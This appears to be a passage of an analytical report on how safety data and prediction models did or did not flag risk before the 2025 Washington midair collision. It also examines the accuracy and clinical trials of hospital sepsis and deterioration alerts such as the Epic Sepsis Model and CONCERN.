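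In March 2025, Homendy said that these figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, as reported by FlightGlobal. But the count works out at 390 events a month, exactly the rate that the final analysis gives for a system called ARIA. ARIA automatically picks out risky situations by applying set criteria to aircraft position data, so it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

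Several other systems held evidence too:

| Record | What it held near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from pilots and controllers | More than 18 close calls a year | Several organisations reviewed their own reports |
| TCAS manoeuvre instructions, from ground receivers | About 15 a month | Nobody actively monitored them |
| ARIA | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | FAA staff reviewed selected events one by one |
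| PDARS, an FAA archive of radar data | 66 encounters a month within 1,000 feet on two helicopter routes, and 5.6 within 500 feet | The FAA did not use it to track close encounters |

The rates range from fewer than two a month to 390 because they count different things over different periods, and none of them is wrong. But an official could quote the 18 reports a year to play down the problem, or ARIA to support taking action. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that even the investigators' early and later estimates conflicted, so the NTSB set up a group to sort out the data.

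The radar archive also contained evidence about helicopters' altitude. Price reports that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded its altitude limits at least once. A CBS News analysis found that one helicopter in ten near the accident site was above the 200-foot limit in the year before the collision. The Army could have learned from either figure that the limit was not reliably keeping its helicopters low.

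The Army did not have these figures. It had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, took no part in the industry's data-sharing programme and did not ask the FAA for data. The brigade's pilots had filed no reports of near-collisions. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to the programme but had no access to ARIA or the radar archive. It reviewed TCAS alerts from its own aircraft, often several months late.

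Helicopter operators mostly did not know that they were setting off these alerts. When a helicopter without TCAS triggers an alert on an airliner, the helicopter's pilots hear nothing. One operator learned of its involvement and changed its procedures, which suggests that passing on the data could have helped, at almost no cost.

### Why reviewers found no near-collisions

The FAA had access to most of the data. Broderick, in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident*, reported that a key FAA risk tool had not found one near-collision among more than 800 incidents around Washington. In Homendy's account, most of the blame lies with what people did with the output rather than with the software.

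Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA generated 874 preliminary reports for the area. FAA staff reviewed each one and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period.

The radar archive makes a count of zero hard to believe. The FAA's separate database of near-collisions relies on pilots' judgement that there was a hazard, which generally means a distance of less than 500 feet (Michigan Public (2025), in a report the day after the collision). Helicopters on two routes near the airport came that close to airliners 5.6 times a month on average. At that rate there would have been about 200 such encounters in three years, and it is unlikely that all of them were harmless.

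Homendy says the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. If a helicopter pilot had accepted responsibility for visual separation, passing close to a jet might break no rule, so a reviewer could find nothing to classify. The reviewers also did not normally look up voluntary reports of the same event. Because they judged each encounter separately, nobody was responsible for asking why encounters kept happening on the same route.

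The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* starts with the placement of the helicopter route so close to the approach path. It also includes the FAA's failure to regularly review its routes and the available data, and to act on recommendations. The other causes were the overuse of visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the airplane, the tower's workload and the Army's handling of altimeter errors. The NTSB lists poor data sharing as a contributing factor.

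The failure to review the data was one of many, and even a perfect review would have saved lives only if the FAA had then moved or closed the route.

### When danger becomes part of normal

The Potomac case shows a weakness in any system that learns what is normal from past records. There were 390 close encounters a month, or about 13 a day. A model trained on those years would have learned to treat helicopters passing near landing jets at this airport as normal, just as a shipping model learns ferry routes.

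There were about 1.6 encounters for every 100 commercial operations. A detector that flagged the most unusual 1% of flights might therefore miss ordinary encounters. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also produce many more false alerts.

The 85 closest encounters, in which aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, would have been easier to find. They amount to one in about 11,000 operations, or roughly two a month, so a model that measured the distance between aircraft could have flagged them as rare. A model that scored each aircraft separately would probably have missed even these, just as ship models overlook near misses between vessels that are each on a normal course.

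A precursor model would instead have lacked a recent collision at the airport to learn from. Near-collisions would be the natural substitute, but the FAA's reviewers had not labelled any of the 874 reports as one. A model trained on their decisions would have learned to classify nothing in the area as a near-collision.

People adapt similarly. Homendy explains that visual separation had worked so often that controllers came to expect it to, which made a failure harder to notice. Controllers described a "make it work" approach to heavy traffic, which became routine. In 2023, the tower also dropped a requirement to log when and why one person took over both the helicopter and airliner positions, as one person did on the night of the collision. This removed a record that could have shown how common the practice had become.

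A fixed limit based on what is safe, rather than on what usually happens, avoids this problem. Two aircraft 75 feet apart are in danger however often this happens. For this reason, one of the NTSB's 50 recommendations asks the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they occur. Another asks the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near-collision or a TCAS manoeuvre instruction while the data are still available.

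### Was the danger clear only in hindsight?

Warnings are easy to find in old data once you know where the accident happened. If dozens of airports had similar records and no collisions, the records for Washington were weak evidence that a collision was coming.

Individually, the encounters were almost useless as warnings of the collision. There were 15,214 of them in the 39 months ending a month before it. Even the 85 closest had ended safely, so no analyst could have predicted the night or the flight from any one of them.

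Washington did not stand out much in the voluntary reports either. Michigan Public found 30 near-collisions at the airport in a national database of more than 8,700, or about one in 290. Homendy points out that airports are difficult to compare without a standard measure of "too close".

The objection is weaker when choosing which places to investigate. By March 2025, the FAA was examining ten "hot spots" where helicopters and airliners share crowded airspace, including Chicago and Anchorage, according to FlightGlobal. Suppose it had drawn up a list of that length before the collision, with Washington on it. The other nine places might never have had an accident. But a team can investigate ten places, and most would probably benefit from the attention. A list of places can therefore be useful even when its precision would be far too low for an alert about individual flights.

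The best answer to the objection is that anyone with the helicopter chart and the approach path could have worked out, without encounter counts, that the helicopter route and the approach path were about 75 feet apart at best. FAA rules required an annual review of such charts, but the agency could not produce any record of having done one for Washington.

Local controllers had also found the problem before the accident, without machine learning. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group that proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the proposal. It also rejected their request to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying that the term applied to movements on the ground.

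### What the FAA changed

The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, told Congress in March 2025, "Clearly, something was missed." He said the agency receives tens of millions of pieces of safety data and was now using machine learning and language models to scan incident reports and other records for areas of concern.

This is a sensible use of the technology, since no team can read that many reports. But the volume of reports does not fully explain the failure, because FAA staff had already reviewed the 874 ARIA reports and managers had heard from the working group.

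The FAA also began to use position data as the NTSB thought it should have done earlier. It counted close encounters around helicopter routes at other airports and identified hazards. Homendy notes that this analysis left out Washington. The FAA later said it had studied Washington separately, but it had not given the NTSB that study by the time of the final report.

According to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, the agency permanently closed the dangerous part of Route 4 in March 2025. It also ended visual separation between helicopters and other aircraft within five miles of the airport, and in January 2026 it made permanent the limits on non-essential helicopter flights there. These changes address the cause directly and do not rely on anyone responding to an alert.

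The agency also required military aircraft to broadcast their positions more often. That should help newer warning systems, but it would not have prevented this collision, because radar was already tracking the helicopter and the jet could not receive such broadcasts.

The clearest example of a change elsewhere is in Los Angeles, where aircraft circling Van Nuys Airport were coming into conflict with airliners landing at nearby Burbank. In 2025, the FAA tried lowering the Van Nuys traffic pattern by 200 feet. Preliminary data showed fewer TCAS alerts on the Burbank approach, and the agency made the change permanent in January 2026.

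The FAA used its safety data as it should, by finding a place with repeated conflicts, changing the airspace layout and checking whether alerts fell. The evidence that the change worked is thin, because the timeline has no figures and a quiet few months could also reduce alerts. The FAA credits its review of airports with mixed traffic, but does not say that machine learning found the problem.

### Tools that find danger and tools that manage traffic

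Two kinds of AI tool reached the FAA in 2026, and news reports can make them sound alike.

In June, the FAA announced models that look for safety patterns. Werner (2026), in *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, writes that they should identify locations that cause more problems than normal, so that the agency can respond with new guidance, investment or upgrades. Such a tool might have drawn attention to Route 4. But if the models compare each airport with its own past, a place that has always been dangerous will seem normal. They need to compare airports with one another, or with a fixed standard of safe separation.

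In September, the FAA launched the $875 million Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) platform (ch-aviation's *US FAA to launch AI-driven platform to aid ATC issues*). It combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). It is designed to manage the flow of flights, not to search old records for hazards.

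SMART could still improve safety indirectly. The NTSB found that the airport's arrival rate was unsustainable and had strained the tower for years, and better planning might spread those arrivals out. But evenly spaced jets can still cross a badly placed helicopter route. Critics say the programme will not solve the bigger problems with air traffic control (Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

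Some of those problems persist. In August 2026, *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) described another close encounter between an airliner and a helicopter. In November, a committee of the National Academies, which advises the US government on science, found that some of the hazards around Washington remained. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* says that the FAA had not consistently used its safety data to spot new hazards or checked whether its corrections worked. The agency had often corrected breaches of procedure without asking why the hazard existed.

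The committee found one of these hazards by watching and listening to controllers. The helicopter chart states that controllers will assign altitudes, but over four days that month they assigned none, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). Recordings from the night of the collision show the same omission. After the accident, the FAA had also put the word "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitude optional. The Army's agreement with the FAA still treated the charted altitudes as mandatory. A program that searches only radar tracks would find neither problem, because the tracks record where a helicopter flew but not what the controller told its pilot or what the chart required.

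## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals: how often they are right

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. The main treatments, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths. A doctor with a septic patient has hours at most to act on an alert, while an aviation safety analyst may have months.

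The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are also common in less serious illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," said Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Many hospitals therefore use a precursor model to flag patients who may be developing sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used. Its maker, Epic Systems, also supplies the medical records software for about half of American patients.

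### Version 1

Epic released the first version in 2018. The program took items from the patient's record, multiplied each by a fixed weight and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. It updated the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose its own threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

Epic told customers to expect an AUROC of at least 0.76 from its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. With a threshold of six, recall was 33% and precision was 12%, meaning that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Some news reports, including one by Tech Brew (2021), said that the model was correct 63% of the time, which confuses AUROC with precision.

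According to Healthcare Innovation, the model would have flagged 18% of all patients in the Michigan test while missing 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Doctors still gave 60% of the missed patients antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 whom neither the model nor the doctors caught promptly. The model flagged 183 patients who got antibiotics late or not at all. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

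The training labels were part of the problem. Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. MedCity News (2021) quoted the criticism that the model learned "which patients will be billed for sepsis". Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that doctors miss sepsis, so a model trained this way learns to recognise only the cases doctors noticed, and only when they noticed them. England's health alarms had a similar weakness, because their labels recorded what epidemiologists had decided.

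Results also varied from one hospital to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies with 922,754 patient encounters and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The number of alerts could also change within a single hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, when staff had the least time to answer them.

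### Inputs that reveal what doctors already suspect

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as both an input and a label, which can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2 p.m., suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics and a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood). At 2:15 the model receives the antibiotic order and its score crosses the alert threshold. At 3 p.m. the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher would record a correct alert with 45 minutes of lead time, but the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert and learned nothing from it.

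Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They looked for the first order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then evaluated the model three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores.

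| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, even after sepsis began | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the first suspicious order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

By the last measure, the model was no better than guessing. Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 arose because predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, more than half of the first model's drop came from having earlier and sparser data, and the rest from losing the information in doctors' orders. Whatever the cause, neither model could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did.

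### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones. The labels now come from Sepsis-3, an international definition, instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients' data, which researchers call local tuning.

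*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It covered 227,091 encounters, which were hospital stays or emergency department visits, in four American health systems. All four had tuned the model locally and were using its alerts. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that gave 60% recall.

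| Health system | Base rate | Threshold | AUROC | False-alert rate | Precision | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 3.2 hours |

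Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. At the same recall, the old model's precision was only 7% to 14%.

Michigan's precision follows from the other figures. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly left alone, was 0.83, so its false-alert rate was 0.17. Bayes' theorem then gives

(0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 13%

Out of 1,000 patients at Michigan, 41 develop sepsis. The model flags 25 of them, along with 163 of the 959 patients who do not develop it, so its precision is 13%. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, yet precision was higher because only 4% of patients without sepsis were flagged, compared with 17% at Michigan. With a 4% false-alert rate, Michigan's precision would have been 39%.

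The 60% recall excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that period. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If such cases count as missed, recall falls to about 42% there and to between 48% and 54% at the other three sites. Staff may be most likely to notice these patients unaided because they are so ill on arrival, but a hospital should not expect the model to help with them.

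### Did version 2 get ahead of the doctors?

Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Among the patients it caught, the model's median lead over that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, which would be enough time to re-examine a patient and start treatment.

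These lead times should be read with some caution because they are measured from when a patient's score first crosses the threshold. If a patient sets off an alert on arrival, recovers, and three days later develops sepsis from an infection caught in hospital, this counts as a correct alert with three days of lead time. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis began. Some of these alerts were probably responses to early signs of the same illness, but it is unlikely that all of them were. Michigan's long lead time may also be partly due to its low threshold, which a patient's score would cross sooner.

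Dutta and colleagues ran a similar check at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, with less consistent results. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and tested a locally trained model whose scores staff could not see. Leaving out scores from after the first antibiotic or culture order left the AUROC at 0.89, but leaving out those from after the first lactate test cut it to 0.75. This drop may not reflect the same kind of leak as before, because the average precision across thresholds rose at the same time. That rise suggests that the calculation had narrowed to patients ill enough to need the test, among whom sepsis is both more common and harder to pick out.

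Other companies now advertise that their systems can find sepsis before doctors suspect it. Bayesian Health says its system is the first AI device with this ability that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The FDA gives this type of clearance to devices it considers substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and hospitals cannot tell from it how many of the alerts will be true.

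### Why hospitals need different thresholds

The alert threshold that identified 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed far more than 40% of its cases, while Emory's staff would have received many more false alerts with Michigan's. The score is not a percentage risk, and local tuning changes its meaning at each site.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than on sepsis that begins in hospital. The AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres that treat more complicated patients for longer, and most of their cases began later in the stay.

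The mix of patients can also inflate the AUROC. An emergency department sees many people with sprains and minor cuts, and almost any model can tell them from someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those who went from the emergency department to a ward. Among those admitted patients, a threshold of 18 gave a precision of 19.5% and a recall of 69%, but flagged more than a third of them. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should therefore test the model on ward patients, since a good result for the whole hospital may come mostly from people who were never at much risk.

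### Counting each patient once

Most of the figures so far count each patient once. If a patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, that counts as one correct alert. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and at Michigan half of all patients had at least 93 scores.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after arriving. The score, calculated every 15 minutes, is above the threshold for the first ten hours, drops below it, and rises above it again for the last two hours before sepsis. Counting by patient, this is one correct alert and no false ones. But for a doctor who wants to know whether sepsis is likely in the next four hours, the first 40 scores above the threshold were wrong and the last eight were right, a precision of 17%.

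Wong and colleagues also counted this way, treating each score above the threshold as an alert:

| Sepsis begins within | Alerts evaluated per true one | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 to 69 | 2% to 4% |
| 12 hours | 21 to 35 | 3% to 5% |
| Rest of the stay | 4 to 8 | 13% to 26% |

Precision improves with a longer period because each alert has more time to come true. In the 2021 test of version 1, the four-hour figure was 109. Staff would not make 69 trips to a bedside, since many of those alerts are consecutive scores from the same patient. Even so, the figure shows how rarely a high score means that sepsis is about to begin. The longer periods suit a different use, such as putting a patient on a watchlist, for which four to eight alerts per true one is reasonable.

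The difference between counting by patient and counting by prediction was larger at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations there, using an alert threshold of 25, the starting point that Epic recommends. Staff could not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 counting by patient but 0.62 counting each prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

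Tuttle and colleagues explain why the first method is too generous. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which left out any earlier false alerts. For everyone else they took the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alert. The method also requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which a doctor looking at an alert does not know.

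The drop to 0.62 is much larger than elsewhere. With a four-hour period, the AUROC in the four-system study was still 0.75 to 0.86, and with an eight-hour period it was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. One likely reason is that Tufts used the general version of the model, without local tuning. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour, starting two hours after admission, and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Sepsis is most common early on, so a model can score much better in the usual calculation just by giving high scores to new arrivals. The Tufts method removes that advantage, which makes it a harder test but perhaps a better guide to what the model adds on a ward.

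### When muting hides the later alert

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, much as refinery operators shelve an alarm they already know about. Eight hours of muting can replace as many as 32 consecutive alerts with one. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, this greatly reduced alerts at all four sites, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

At Tufts, the same eight-hour rule cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert first, and the rule then mutes the true alert that would have followed.

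For example, a patient's score might cross the threshold at 9 a.m. A nurse checks, finds nothing wrong, and the system mutes further alerts until 5 p.m. The patient gets worse and the score jumps at 1 p.m., but the system sends no alert. Sepsis begins at 5:10 p.m. Because muting delayed the second alert until 5 p.m., the hospital gets ten minutes of warning from it instead of more than four hours.

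The timing at Tufts makes this likely to happen often. In the first two hours after arrival, 13.6% of predictions were high enough to raise an alert, compared with less than 3% later. Alerts for many patients would therefore have been muted for most of their first hours in hospital, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival.

The two studies are compatible. Wong and colleagues counted how many alerts muting removed, while Tuttle and colleagues measured how muting changed the accuracy of the rest. A hospital that looked only at the first result would see no drawback to muting. The figure of 0.53 probably exaggerates the harm, though, because a nurse who has answered one alert may watch that patient more closely all day, and the calculation does not include that benefit. The result also comes from one untuned model, and local tuning might reduce the early false alerts that cause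 the harm.

One possible remedy, which neither study tested, is to let a much higher score trigger a new alert even while alerts are muted, like the second high-level alarm on a refinery tank. In the example, a jump from 27 to 60 at 1 p.m. would then trigger one.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers must choose a definition, and their choice changes the results. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 against three definitions on the same 198,494 encounters. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, requires signs of inflammation and organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track national trends, requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

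| Definition | Share of encounters | AUROC | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The precision and lead times are for thresholds that balance recall against false alerts. The model had its highest AUROC with SEP-1 but much lower precision than with Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. The lead time for the Adult Sepsis Event was short because onset under that definition typically came 1.7 hours after patients arrived.

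Under the Sepsis-3 definition, with an alert threshold of nine, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. That is about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, or 28 per hospital, and about three of those 28 would develop sepsis. A higher threshold would flag fewer patients, but at every threshold no more than half of those flagged had sepsis.

Different definitions of sepsis also explain part of the earlier disagreement over version 1. One study that identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had, found an AUROC of 0.83 for the model, compared with 0.63 at Michigan. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh said of Epic in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He thought a definition based on billing codes had little clinical meaning.

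When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody ever recognises or treats therefore counts as false. Alerts could help these patients most, but researchers cannot tell from the studies how many there are. A false alert can also be counted as correct when the model is in live use, because a doctor who responds by ordering a culture and antibiotics makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, so this effect was probably small.

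### How Epic and its defenders reply

In 2021, Epic said that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital would do before using the model. The company told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

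Epic was right that a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have lowered recall, which was already only 33%. When a later study found that the model's alerts came late, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that a lower threshold would make them earlier. That is also correct, but a hospital cannot get both fewer false alerts and earlier ones by moving the threshold. It needs a model that better distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it, which version 2 does to some extent.

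Epic's case for version 2 is stronger. The company said in 2022 that doctors from several large health care organisations had helped it choose Sepsis-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. In 2026 it told Vaidya, a health care journalist, that the poor results in the meta-analysis came largely from its first-generation models, and that an independent study had validated the current one at four health systems. That describes Wong and colleagues' study fairly, but they also warned about low precision and too many alerts. In August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

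Local tuning seems to help, but the evidence is indirect. All four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned the model, so the study had no untuned version for comparison, and Tufts also differed from them in its patients and methods. A hospital could test this for itself by running both versions silently on the same patients for a few months.

Some doctors argue that even an imprecise alert may be useful if the response to it is quick and safe. A nurse can recheck a patient's temperature and blood pressure in a few minutes, so seven unnecessary checks for each true case may be acceptable, but seven unnecessary courses of antibiotics would not be. Wong and colleagues recommend such a bedside check before any treatment. In a trial at MetroHealth, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the model's alerts, even though the trial used the less accurate version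 1.

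## Hospital early warnings: trials of whether alerts save lives

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that among the 598 patients with sepsis in the MetroHealth trial, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Patients in the alert group may have got antibiotics sooner partly because the software alerted a pharmacist as well as the emergency doctors.

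An alert can save a life only if somebody receives it, believes it, has time to respond and knows what to do. Suppose 100 patients will die unless staff treat them earlier. The model flags 60 of them in time, and staff act promptly on half of those alerts. If earlier treatment saves one in five of those 30 patients, six survive. Raising the model's recall from 60% to 70% would save one more patient than the original six, while persuading staff to act promptly on 80% of the alerts would save three or four more.

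### A simple score against machine-learned ones

Many hospital early warning systems look for any serious deterioration, not only sepsis. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and a nurse can add them up without a computer. The Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 measures from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

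*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well NEWS and three commercial AI scores predicted death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The study covered 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

| Score | AUROC | Precision, lower threshold | Precision, higher threshold | Median lead time, higher threshold |
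|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (machine-learned) | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS (simple points) | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |

Every score had a recall of about 51% at the lower thresholds and nearly the same false-alert rate at the higher ones. NEWS was more precise than the Epic and Rothman scores at both settings, although its AUROC was practically the same as the Rothman Index's. eCART, which uses machine learning, did best, so machine learning can still help. But at least one of the researchers is affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCART, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

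These figures would give a hospital little reason to choose the Epic index, but two hospital groups have reported better results for patients after setting up a response to its alerts.

### How to test an alert

If deaths fall after a hospital switches on an alert, the reason may be that the hospital hired more nurses that year or admitted healthier patients. Random assignment deals with this problem, because in a large enough trial the groups should differ only in whether staff see the alert.

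Researchers can randomise individual patients, but the same staff then look after both groups. If the alerts lead them to watch all their patients more closely, the trial will underestimate the benefit. Many trials therefore randomise whole wards instead (cluster randomisation). In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the alert and eventually gets it, in random order. More of the data with the alert come from later months, so researchers have to adjust for anything else that changed over time.

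### CONCERN: nurses' worry as a warning

Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change much. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how a system called CONCERN turns the frequency and timing of these checks into an hourly risk score. A green, yellow or red icon appears beside the patient's name on a list that the patient's nurses and doctors all see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals in the trial kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient.

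Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model often alerted doctors to sepsis they already suspected. CONCERN also relies on what staff suspect, but it alerts doctors to a nurse's concern, which they may not yet share.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the north-eastern US. Half of the units showed the icon for a year.

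| | Icon shown | Icon not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths counted | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) |

The researchers reported a 35.6% lower risk of death. The raw death rates differ by 42% in relative terms, but by only four deaths per 1,000 stays. NEJM Clinician describes this as one death avoided for every 250 patients.

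The 35.6% comes from a hazard ratio of 0.644, which compares how fast patients in the two groups were dying at each point in their stay, adjusted for age, other illnesses and time in intensive care. The last adjustment matters because deaths are much more common in intensive care, and the group without the icon included 12 intensive care units while the other had nine. A 35.6% reduction in the 0.95% death rate would mean about 3.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays, or about one for every 300 patients.

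Neither figure covers every death, because the analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event. If staff moved a patient to intensive care unexpectedly and the patient died there a week later, the death did not count. The group with the icon had more of these transfers, which could make the system look better than it was.

That is unlikely to explain the whole result. At the other group's rates, the icon group would have had about 447 transfers instead of 505, and 314 deaths instead of 181. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, more than half of the 133-death gap would remain. A count of every death, including those after sepsis or a transfer, would settle the question.

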